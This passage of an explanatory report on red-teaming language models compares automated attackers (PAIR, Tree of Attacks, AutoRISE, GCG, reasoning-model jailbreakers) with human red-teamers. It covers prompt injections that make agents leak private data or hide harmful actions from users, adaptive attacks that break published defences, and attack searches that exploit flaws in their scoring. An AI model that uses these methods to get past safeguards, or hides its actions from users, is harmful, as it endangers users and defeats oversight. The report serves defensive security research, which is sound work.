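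With an attacker score of $a$ and a target score of $t$, the gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

It is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. The attack success rate $s$, by goal, also enters the formula as log-odds, which keeps the prediction between 0% and 100%:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta - 0.79)}}.$$

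The slope, 1.73, determines how quickly the success rate changes with the gap between the two models' scores, and the intercept, −0.79, determines the success rate when the scores are equal.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.46 | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | +1.25 | 80% |

Suppose the grocer's chatbot runs on a model that scores 0.62, and someone attacks it with a model that scores 0.85. The curve predicts that the attacker will extract about 80% of the forbidden words. If the grocer moves to a model that scores 0.85, the prediction falls to 31%, even with the same attack program. To raise it to 50%, the attacker needs a model that scores about 0.90, and neither the grocer nor the attacker has to learn anything to switch models.

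The 31% is the least certain of these numbers. The curves that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to individual targets mostly have positive intercepts, which put the success rate above 50% when attacker and target are equally capable. The curve is therefore more useful for showing how success changes as the gap widens than for predicting how often attacks on a particular model will succeed.

It also suggests that an unchanged chatbot gets easier to attack as attackers get better models. If the grocer keeps the model that scores 0.85, attackers who upgrade from a model that scores 0.62 to one that scores 0.85 and then to one that scores 0.93 would see their success rate rise from 5% to 31% and then to 66%. Panfilov and colleagues likewise argue that open models become more dangerous to existing systems as they improve.

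### The forecast for human attackers

People do not improve as quickly as models do. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed ability, including human red-teamers, may become ineffective against future models.

If a skilled person would score 0.90 on the benchmark, the curve implies that they would succeed 31% of the time against a target with the same score, 11% against one that scores 0.95, and less than 1% against one that scores 0.99. If this is right, years of practice at writing jailbreaks will soon be of very little use, whichever profession the practice came from.

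There are good reasons to doubt the forecast. Panfilov and colleagues built the curve from models attacking models, and a person's score on exam questions may be a poor measure of how well they can deceive a chatbot. Few serious attackers work entirely by hand, and those who use an attacker model improve whenever the model does.

The benchmark also gets less informative near the top. The gap between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 is 0.70, about the same as between 0.50 and 0.67. According to the curve, an attacker at 0.98 would succeed only 12% of the time against a target at 0.99. Those scores differ by one question in a hundred, and a few mistakes in the answer key could produce that difference. Any forecast about the strongest models would need a harder test.

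### Targets that do not fit the curve

Some early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, which those scores do not measure. PAIR had likewise succeeded far more often against GPT-4 than against the much weaker Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Safety training also makes many models unwilling to write jailbreaks, so the attacker's score in the formula should be that of the best model willing to attack, which may be noticeably lower than that of the best model on the market. If the best willing attacker scores 0.85 and the target 0.90, the curve predicts success on about 17% of goals. Part of an operator's skill is knowing how to narrow that gap.

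Specialised training can also make an attacker succeed far more often than the curve would predict. The small open model that Yin and colleagues trained never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna before training, as the curve would predict, but usually did within ten tries afterwards. The attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, so the comparison is loose, but the gap in general ability between the two models must still have been very large.

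Panfilov and colleagues also did not vary the operator. Their results show that attacker strength matters a great deal when the method stays the same, but they can't show that it matters more than the choices a trained person makes. In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests with a single attacker model, switching from PAIR to Tree of Attacks nearly doubled the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and switching to a cheaper evaluator then cut it to almost nothing. Either choice can change the result as much as a large difference in attacker strength.

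### Reasoning models that attack unaided

A strong enough attacker might make some of those choices itself. PAIR and Tree of Attacks give the attacker model a lot of help, including a search procedure and a score after every attempt, but Hagendorff and colleagues removed nearly all of that help.

Each of the four reasoning models used as attackers received one set of instructions containing a harmful request. The conversation opened with "Hi!", and the attacker then had ten turns to get the target to comply. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build trust and escalate gradually. The attacker could also plan in private, because the target never saw its reasoning.

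Three models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker, and both it and Grok 3 were among the targets. Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the three scores and counted only a 5 as a success, the score for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. An average of 5 should mean that all three judges gave a 5.

The 97.14% success rate counts a request as fulfilled if any of the 36 pairs got a 5. Measured per reply, the rate was far lower, ranging from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for requests about cybercrime. The per-reply rate somewhat understates the danger, since the early turns of a conversation are often small talk.

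For each attacker, the table shows the share of requests on which it got a 5 from at least one of the nine targets, and how many of the targets' 6,300 replies to it were refusals.

| Attacker model | Requests with at least one success | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 2,003 |

Qwen3 235B did badly for reasons that had little to do with its exam scores. It often told the target which tactics it would use, against its instructions, and sometimes confused its role with the target's and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Rahman and colleagues had found that only Qwen-3 models consistently agreed to write attacks, so a model can be willing to attack and still do it poorly.

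The others also behaved differently after succeeding. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the reply as harmful and withdrew from the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which gave it the highest average harm score of the four. An operator wanting the most complete answer would prefer Grok 3 Mini, even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

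Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning mattered by giving the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Only four of the 900 replies it drew scored a 5. DeepSeek-R1 has the same base model, so this is good evidence that training in reasoning can turn a poor attacker into a strong one. However, the test used only ten of the requests, and the researchers had refined the instructions for reasoning models. PAIR had already succeeded with weaker attackers that did not reason at length, because its program supplied the structure. Reasoning seems to replace some of the work that a tool's developers used to do.

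The attacker model has not replaced all of the human work. Hagendorff and colleagues refined its instructions through extensive pretesting and included a list of persuasive strategies. The attackers mostly used these strategies and showed little creativity beyond them. Flattery and other ways of building rapport appeared in about 85% of their messages, and educational or research framing in about 69%. Running this attack takes no expertise, but writing the list required knowing which tactics work on language models.

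### Differences between the targets

When the researchers sent the requests directly, without an attacker, the targets rarely complied. Even DeepSeek-V3, the least guarded, gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4% of them. Against the reasoning models, the targets differed greatly:

| Target model | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
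| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet complied with two of the 70 requests. Chance cannot explain the difference between 3% and 90%, but small differences mean little with samples of this size. The 95% confidence interval for o4-mini, for example, runs from 24% to 46%.

General ability cannot explain the order either. Llama 3.1 70B is older and weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet attacks on it succeeded less than half as often. The same four attackers did very well or failed almost completely depending on how the developer had trained the target. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures show how much targets can differ, not how safe any current product is.

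A simple defence also had a large effect. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had pushed towards harmful content. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply, and the average highest score per conversation fell from about 4.0 to 2.6. They did not measure whether the reminder made the target refuse harmless requests. They also did not adapt the attack to the reminder, so someone who knew about it might do better.

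Hagendorff and colleagues expect the overall trend to favour attackers, because each generation of models reasons better and so is better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. They call this "alignment regression". Claude 4 Sonnet's result shows that a developer can resist this trend, at least for a while.

### AutoRISE: an agent that rewrites the attack program

In all these methods, people wrote the attack program and the attacker model worked within it. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) of Microsoft gave the program itself to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6.

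Suppose a program attacks the grocer's chatbot with stories and crossword clues. PAIR would keep rewording individual requests. AutoRISE's agent reads the results and notices that stories work for mangoes and crosswords for pineapples. It then changes the code so that the program picks the trick according to the fruit, or adds a function that hides a crossword inside a story. Each cycle has four steps:

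1. The agent reads the last results, including success rates for each technique and the judges' reasons.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the program.
3. A separate testing program, which the agent can't change, runs the new version for five minutes and scores it.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version. It writes down what it learned either way.

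The success rate by attempt makes up 60% of the score. The variety of the prompts, their novelty, the number of harm categories covered and the number of targets broken make up 10% each. Three models from different companies judge the replies, and an attack counts if at least two agree.

This is close to a machine-learning researcher's daily work. Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to write code mattered by running the agent against GPT-4.1 under three sets of limits, for 30 cycles each. The success rates are per attempt.

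| What the agent could change | Best cycle | Average of cycles 18 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 55% | 46% |
| Settings, instructions and new prompt templates | 83% | 64% |
| The whole program | 85% | 79% |

The last two versions did almost equally well in their best cycles, so the main benefit of rewriting the whole program was that the attack kept working. New templates helped for only a cycle or two before the prompts became too similar again. The largest improvement for the agent that could add templates came from rewriting the general instructions with advice about the particular target, which a person could do without writing code.

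### The 17-point gain

Gautam and colleagues then turned the agent's successful attacks into two fixed sets of 200 prompts. The agent had developed the "Standard" set against four moderately defended models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the "Frontier" set against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

On five models that the agent had never attacked, an average of 40.0% of the Standard set's prompts succeeded, compared with 23.0% for JBDistill-Bench, the best existing set.

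Success rates varied widely between target models. The Standard set succeeded 88% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to one of the models the agent had practised on, but only 3% against GPT-5.2. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the two averages are 28.0% and 19.5%, so the gain is half as large. The Standard set did slightly worse than JBDistill-Bench against Kimi-K2.5, and worse than another existing set, WildJailbreak, against Grok 4.

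The test also compares lists of prompts rather than attackers. Gautam and colleagues sent each list to the targets unchanged, whereas PAIR and Tree of Attacks adapt to every reply, so the result doesn't establish whether AutoRISE would beat those methods.

The Frontier set is better evidence of what a capable agent can do when familiar techniques fail. The techniques in the starting program succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent eventually found two that worked better. One taught the target a made-up letter code, and the other put many harmless questions and answers before the request. Together they accounted for 97% of its successes. The final set succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 26.8% against o4-mini, compared with at most 1.4% and 11.0% for the existing sets.

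Gautam and colleagues describe these two techniques as discoveries, but researchers had published versions of both in 2024. The agent's instructions also listed attack techniques and gave hints for well-defended models. The agent may have remembered existing ideas and adapted them until they worked, though that is still most of what an operator needs from it.

The two runs together cost about $116 and took 15.4 hours, without training models or using special hardware. A person with the same knowledge would charge far more for two days of work. But the experiment tested only one coding agent, so while it shows that an agent does better with more freedom, it doesn't show how much worse a weaker agent would do or how much better a skilled person would do with the same tools.

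### What the operator still has to do

AutoRISE ran without supervision only because people had prepared it carefully. Gautam and colleagues chose the targets, the eight categories of harm, the judges and the weights in the score, and the agent could not change any of them.

The researchers first copied their judging instructions from an established benchmark, under which a reply that merely discussed a harmful topic counted as harmful help. When they checked the verdicts against 1,100 examples that people had labelled, on average only 66.5% of the replies marked as harmful were actually harmful. New instructions raised this to 91.3%.

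If nobody had checked, the agent would have improved its score over its 15 hours partly by getting chatbots to talk about unpleasant subjects. A stronger agent would probably have got better at that too. Judging was also the largest expense, at 54% to 72% of the budget in each run.

Some findings are hard to check even with good judges. Hagendorff and colleagues could not confirm that all the harmful instructions they obtained were accurate. They checked some by hand but could not safely run every piece of harmful code, and judging the rest takes someone who knows the subject.

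A prompt that works once may also fail when it is sent again. When Gautam and colleagues resent the Frontier prompts, a given prompt worked only about 29% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 43% against o4-mini. If an operator reports a success after one try, the developer may not be able to reproduce it.

Someone must also decide what is worth attacking and obtain permission and access. Testing a public chatbot may require only an account and a credit card, but testing an agent inside a company may require building a copy of the system, creating test accounts and agreeing with the owner on what the software may touch. Security-trained practitioners learn this as part of their profession. A better attacker model can help with the paperwork, but only the owner can give consent.

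## The view that human security expertise is still needed

When an attack program gets forbidden text out of a model, someone still has to judge whether that text could hurt anybody, which usually depends on what the model is connected to. People who hold this view argue that only a security specialist can supply that judgement, not a better search or a stronger attacker model.

Suppose the grocer's chatbot writes "pineapple" despite the ban. If only a customer reads the reply, the grocer loses nothing. But if a stock program also reads the chatbot's replies and orders a crate of every fruit they mention, the same reply costs the grocer money, and anyone who can trigger it repeatedly can place many unwanted orders. A judge that checks only for the word "pineapple" gives the reply the same score in both cases.

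An attacker who gets the word has *broken a model* by making it produce output it should have withheld. To get the crates, the attacker must have *breached a system*, which means getting past the whole product's protections and doing real damage. A breach doesn't require a broken model. If the stock program accepts orders from anyone on the internet, an attacker can order pineapples without talking to the chatbot, and no search aimed at the chatbot will find that weakness.

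Schneier (2023) argued in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that the security of machine learning systems depends largely on the same techniques that protect other computers, such as writing software without vulnerabilities and building networks without holes.

### How attackers got past spam and phishing filters

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals attack machine learning with simple tricks and knowledge of the target, rather than the sophisticated algorithms that researchers publish. Several of the team worked at companies, including Meta and Norton, and could describe systems that outsiders rarely see.

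One of these is Facebook's defence against spam. Research papers often assume a single classifier that reads a post, gives a verdict the attacker can see, and allows unlimited attempts. Facebook's posts had to get past four layers:

1. Automation: is a script doing this?
2. Access: is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer's?
4. Application: does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity or hate speech?

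The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the fourth layer. The first layer blocks the rapid repeated queries that black-box searches depend on. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

An attacker can also succeed without fooling the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on image recognition that exploited the step that prepares pictures for the model. This step turned the picture the user submitted into a different one, which the model labelled correctly.

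To find out what criminals do in practice, researchers obtained records from a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the look of well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to evade it. Phishers had altered the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the name on 16. Similar tricks have fooled text-recognition software for decades.

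This evidence does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The researchers picked the pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too subtle to see. They also looked only at pages the detector had classified with low confidence, so they would have missed any attack good enough to produce a wrong classification with high confidence. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

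The point about gradients also doesn't count against PAIR or Tree of Attacks, which don't compute any. A contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed is more relevant to those methods. In 2021, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would not flag them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 9,982 had probably automated its attack. The teams in first and third place relied on knowing how web pages work.

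The winning experts used about one-thirtieth as many queries as the automated attack, but they appear to have spent much more working time. The winners were two people who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though they had been waiting to see how others did and so probably worked for much less than 42 days. One person working alone came third and finished on day 12. The automated attack likely took little human effort. The more closely a target's owner watches for repeated attempts, the more an attacker will care about saving queries rather than labour.

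### Microsoft's lessons from 100 products

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues reached similar conclusions about generative AI in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Their team at Microsoft, founded in 2018, had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. Simple techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that accepted text and images usually refused illegal requests made in text, but often complied when the request was written on the image.

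The team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. The same language model might help a novelist or summarise patients' medical records, and a failure with the medical records would matter far more. Knowing the target also saves effort, because a small model that can't read an encoding doesn't need testing with requests in that encoding.

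Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one operation in which a model's failures mattered only because of the system around it. It had three steps:

1. The testers wrote prompt injections in languages that are rare in training data, and used them to identify Python functions inside the product.
2. They planted another injection in material that the model would read. It made the model write a script that called those functions.
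3. They executed the script, which extracted users' private data.

The model made its mistakes in the first two steps, where it produced only text (information about some functions and a short script). The damage came from the product, which ran the script and contained functions that could reach private data. If the script had run in an isolated environment with no user data, the same injections would have achieved very little.

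The testers wrote these injections by hand. An automated attacker could perhaps have written them too, but only if someone had first asked for them. A judge scoring only the first step would have rated it a minor leak. Someone had to think about the whole product to see that the functions were worth finding.

In another operation, the flaw was outside the model. A video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. By uploading a malicious video file, an attacker could make the server reach internal resources. Updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network solved the problem. PAIR, the fuzzers and the trained attackers all work by sending text to a model, so none of them would have found this flaw.

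Microsoft's team moved from entirely manual testing to testing with automated help by using its free tool, PyRIT, which includes both PAIR and Tree of Attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept such tools but insist that they should not replace people.

The team needed subject specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine, and people who knew other languages and cultures to recognise what would cause harm there. It also worked with psychologists and doctors on how a chatbot should respond to a user in distress. These examples support the need for human expertise in general more than for security training.

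Their account also comes from practitioners describing their own work. It gives no separate counts of the weaknesses found by people and by tools, so readers can't tell from it what automation alone would have missed. The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues is the best source for a direct comparison.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which mainly used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose searches with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks with much larger budgets.

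They used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red teaming. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives that attack's success rate for each goal. For defences that surround an agent's model, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the table lists another model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
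|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | As above | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
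| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | As above | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | As above | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | As above | Search | 71% |
| MELON, on Llama-3.3-70B | Runs the agent again without the user's request and flags any action it repeats | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

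The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text. A reinforcement learning attack got past it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task, instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

Success depended on the target model as well as the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with a defence. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to raise these rates but did not test this.

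Although software generated these attacks, people did a lot of the work. They picked a method for each defence, designed the scoring, and gave the reinforcement-learning attacker the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. They also checked every success by hand, because the attacker sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to copy repeated text, but revealed nothing about the defence.

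Understanding a defence can make an attack much more effective. With information about how MELON worked, the search produced injections that took effect in the real run and stayed harmless in the check, and its success rate rose from 76% to 95%. Security specialists routinely assume that an attacker knows a system's design, a principle that dates from 1883.

The search tried many disguises, formats and languages, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. It seems to have been better at adapting known ideas than at inventing them.

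Some developers still test defences against fixed attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a short written policy that tells an agent to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The policy cut the success rate of one fixed injection against Inkling 1T, another company's model, from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection warns that this test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The warning deserves to be taken seriously because adaptive attacks defeated Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which also rely on prompts.

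### Hundreds of people against one search

The human attackers in the October 2025 study were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They tried to plant injections in agents that used various models and defences. Nasr and colleagues report that the entrants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. But the paper's appendix lists five success rates of 0.0%. These may be tiny rates rounded down, or they may reflect the competition's stricter rule that the agent also had to finish the user's task.

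People and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This is the study's best-known evidence for human attackers, but the appendix shows that the comparison was uneven.

A scenario counted as a success for the humans if any participant broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The automated search ran only once per scenario, with no restarts, although its results varied a lot between runs.

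Suppose a scenario is so hard that each person has only a 2% chance of breaking it. If 200 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

A search with a 30% chance per run would be far better than any of those people and would still usually lose. Ten independent runs would raise its chance to $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$. Real attempts are not fully independent, so these numbers only illustrate how much the crowd gains from its size.

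Individual results were much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, which succeeded in 69% (20 of 29). The search beat the other two people. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and the prizes rewarded short attacks as well as successful ones.

The comparison shows that a single run of a strong search can miss weaknesses that people find. A company that relied on one run would have thought nine of these scenarios were safe. But the comparison provides little evidence about the value of security training. Nasr and colleagues describe entrants to open competitions as ranging from highly skilled to largely inexperienced, and they did not compare security professionals with everyone else, so a crowd of hobbyists might have done as well.

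### Why image classifiers were different

Nasr and colleagues also explain why gradient methods have been less successful against language models than they were early on against image classifiers. Image classifiers suited automated attacks unusually well because an attack had a precise definition, such as making the classifier mislabel an image while changing each pixel by no more than a small amount. Attackers could then use gradients to find the changes that helped.

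Attacks on language models have neither advantage, because there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a language-model defence has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each particular defence.

They allow for exceptions in computer security, namely fuzzing and password cracking, where finding an attack is a fairly simple search problem. Those who see attack search as a form of fuzzing would say that language models are another exception. The study's own results give this view some support, because its search broke most of the defences and typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded. But experts had built the search and chosen where to use it.

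Nasr and colleagues say only that people are often the more successful attackers "at this moment in time". They advise researchers who invent a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

### The 2025 injection competition and its successors

Dziemian and colleagues report on a larger competition in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

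In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply hid this from the user. For example, an injection might make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If the assistant mentioned what it had done, the user could still meet the deadline. This requirement makes the test more like a real breach because it accounts for the user's chance to stop the damage.

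A few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. For four of the five, a single person contributed every successful attack. The most widely applicable template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

The attacks that broke Opus 4.5, the hardest target, were also the most useful against other models. When the researchers reran 44 of these attacks, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An average success rate therefore understates the value of human attackers, because one person who breaks the strongest model may give everyone else an attack that works on the rest.

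However, the competition left out much of what security specialists do. Entrants knew the target action and had a marked place to put their text. A real attacker would first have to discover details such as the names of the agent's tools. Dziemian and colleagues recommend system-level defences, including limits on what an agent can do and designs that prevent untrusted text from controlling its actions.

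Gray Swan, the AI security company that runs the competition, held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. According to Reflection, the recurring competition focuses on irreversible harm, such as leaked or destroyed data and unintended payments. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty, which pays people for successful injections against production harnesses, the software that runs agents in real products. The bounty therefore includes some of the surrounding system that the simulated scenarios lacked. Reflection, a co-sponsor, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

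Gray Swan also trained its own automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques that people used in the competitions. Few of Shade's attempts against Reflection's model Beam worked, but with up to 200 attempts per scenario, it found at least one successful attack in most of the scenarios involving prompt injection or cyberattacks. Once Gray Swan has trained Shade on a new technique that a skilled person found, people without that skill can benefit from it.

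### What trained attackers leave to people

GPT-Red succeeded far more often than people did on scenarios from the 2025 competition. The comparison was uneven, but it still makes one version of this view hard to defend. Once someone has set the scenario and the goal, an automated attacker can write better injections than the average person, and perhaps better ones than the best people.

Setting the scenario for an attack is a different job from carrying it out. For the 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues worked with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute to decide which text an attacker could plausibly control and which actions would hurt the user. In Microsoft's three-step operation, the equivalent work was a large part of the attack, because the testers had to find a route to the private data before they could use it. A scenario about what a model says would not have included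 the outdated video tool.

Better automated attackers also make system design more important for defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise builders to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information it has been given. If the grocer assumes this, the main question becomes whether the chatbot's replies should be able to order fruit without a person's approval, rather than how often someone can extract "pineapple". That question becomes more urgent as attacks succeed more often.

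It is less clear that only people can do this work, because AI agents can also scan networks and exploit ordinary software. The security company Irregular tested Beam's hacking abilities for Reflection. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed none of the end-to-end scenarios, which require planning and carrying out a whole operation. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks.

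Some models that anyone can download are better at hacking than Beam, so they may already do more. A fair test would give an AI agent and a security team the same unfamiliar product and the same amount of time, without telling either where to look. Neither the competitions nor Microsoft's operations included such a test.

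## Whether access to a model's internals still gives an advantage

PAIR, Tree of Attacks and most of the fuzzers need only the target's replies. If these searches can find every weakness a search using the model's weights would find, an attacker gains little from knowing how the model works inside. Practitioners trained in machine learning would then lose one of their clearest advantages, knowing how to use gradients.

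### What likelihoods and gradients add

Suppose an attacker asks the grocer's chatbot to name the spiky fruit in aisle three, then asks it to finish the sentence "A piña colada contains rum, coconut and". The chatbot answers both requests with "Sorry, I can't help with that". If the attacker sees only text, the two failures look identical.

An attacker who could see the model's probabilities for the next token (the token likelihoods) might find the following for the first word of each reply. The last column is the loss, which is lower when "Pineapple" is more probable.

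| Request | Chance of "Sorry" | Chance of "Pineapple" | Loss, $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit in aisle three | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| Piña colada | 93% | 5% | 3.0 |

The second request nearly worked, so the attacker should keep the reference to the cocktail and drop the one to the aisle. Someone with only text access could learn this by sending each request many times. If the chatbot picks its words at random according to these probabilities, the second request will work about once in 20 calls and the first about once in a million.

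With likelihoods, an attacker can score only the requests it has already tried. A single gradient calculation estimates the effect of every possible word swap, and GCG uses these estimates to draw up its shortlist. They are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and replacing a word is a large one.

Few outsiders can still get token likelihoods from the leading commercial models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns them only for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI has stopped providing them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided them. Google's list would help an attacker measure the chance of a likely word, but it would probably leave out a word with one chance in a million.

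In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 still returned token likelihoods with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's forum reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash. Companies can get likelihoods when they test their own models, and GPT-Red sometimes received those of its target's tokens.

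### Tests of gradients, likelihoods and text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested GCG and Tree of Attacks against the same AI agents, on 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal from the AgentDojo benchmark. GCG optimized 30 tokens around the attacker's instruction, while Tree of Attacks used GPT-5 to write injections in plain English.

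In the harder version of the test, each attack had to produce wording that would work for many tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Tree of Attacks succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. A run took 2.4 hours with Tree of Attacks and 21.9 hours with GCG. Nasr and colleagues had also found gradient attacks unreliable.

Tree of Attacks owed much of its lead to GPT-5. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, the attack's success rate fell to 10.7% of attempts, less than half of GCG's, though it still led by 36.6% to 23.0% when it could tailor each injection to a single task. An attacker with the target's weights but no strong attacker model might therefore still do better using gradients.

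Hofer and colleagues also tested a version of GCG that tried random swaps instead of those the gradient favoured, but was otherwise unchanged. It succeeded in about 33% of attempts on two parts of the benchmark, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) got a similar result in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*. With 250,000 evaluations each on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the core of RAILS, their random search method, achieved 42% of goals and GCG achieved 45%, a difference well within the margin of error.

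Both random searches still used likelihoods to decide which swaps to keep. Gradients therefore added little once likelihoods were available, but a search using only the model's text output might not have done as well.

RAILS improved much more when it used the model's whole replies to choose among candidate attacks. A model can open with "Sure, here is" and then refuse, so the input most likely to produce an agreeing opening is not always the best attack. Nurlanov and colleagues saved the candidates from every stage of the search, had the model answer a varied selection of them in full, and kept those that a classifier judged successful. Together with a few final attempts per goal, this raised the success rate from 42% of goals to 80%.

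Gradient attacks also use more computing power. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the operations performed by every model involved in an attack. To succeed on half the goals against Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per goal, PAIR about 39 trillion, and a set of well-known jailbreak templates about 23 trillion. But they allowed each attack only ten steps, and GCG normally runs for hundreds, so the comparison favours methods that work quickly.

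### Claudini

The best recent evidence in favour of white-box attacks is *Claudini* (2026), a March paper from MATS (an AI safety research programme), Imperial College London and several institutes in Tübingen. The researchers gave a coding agent, usually Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods, including GCG and many of its descendants, and asked it to invent a better one.

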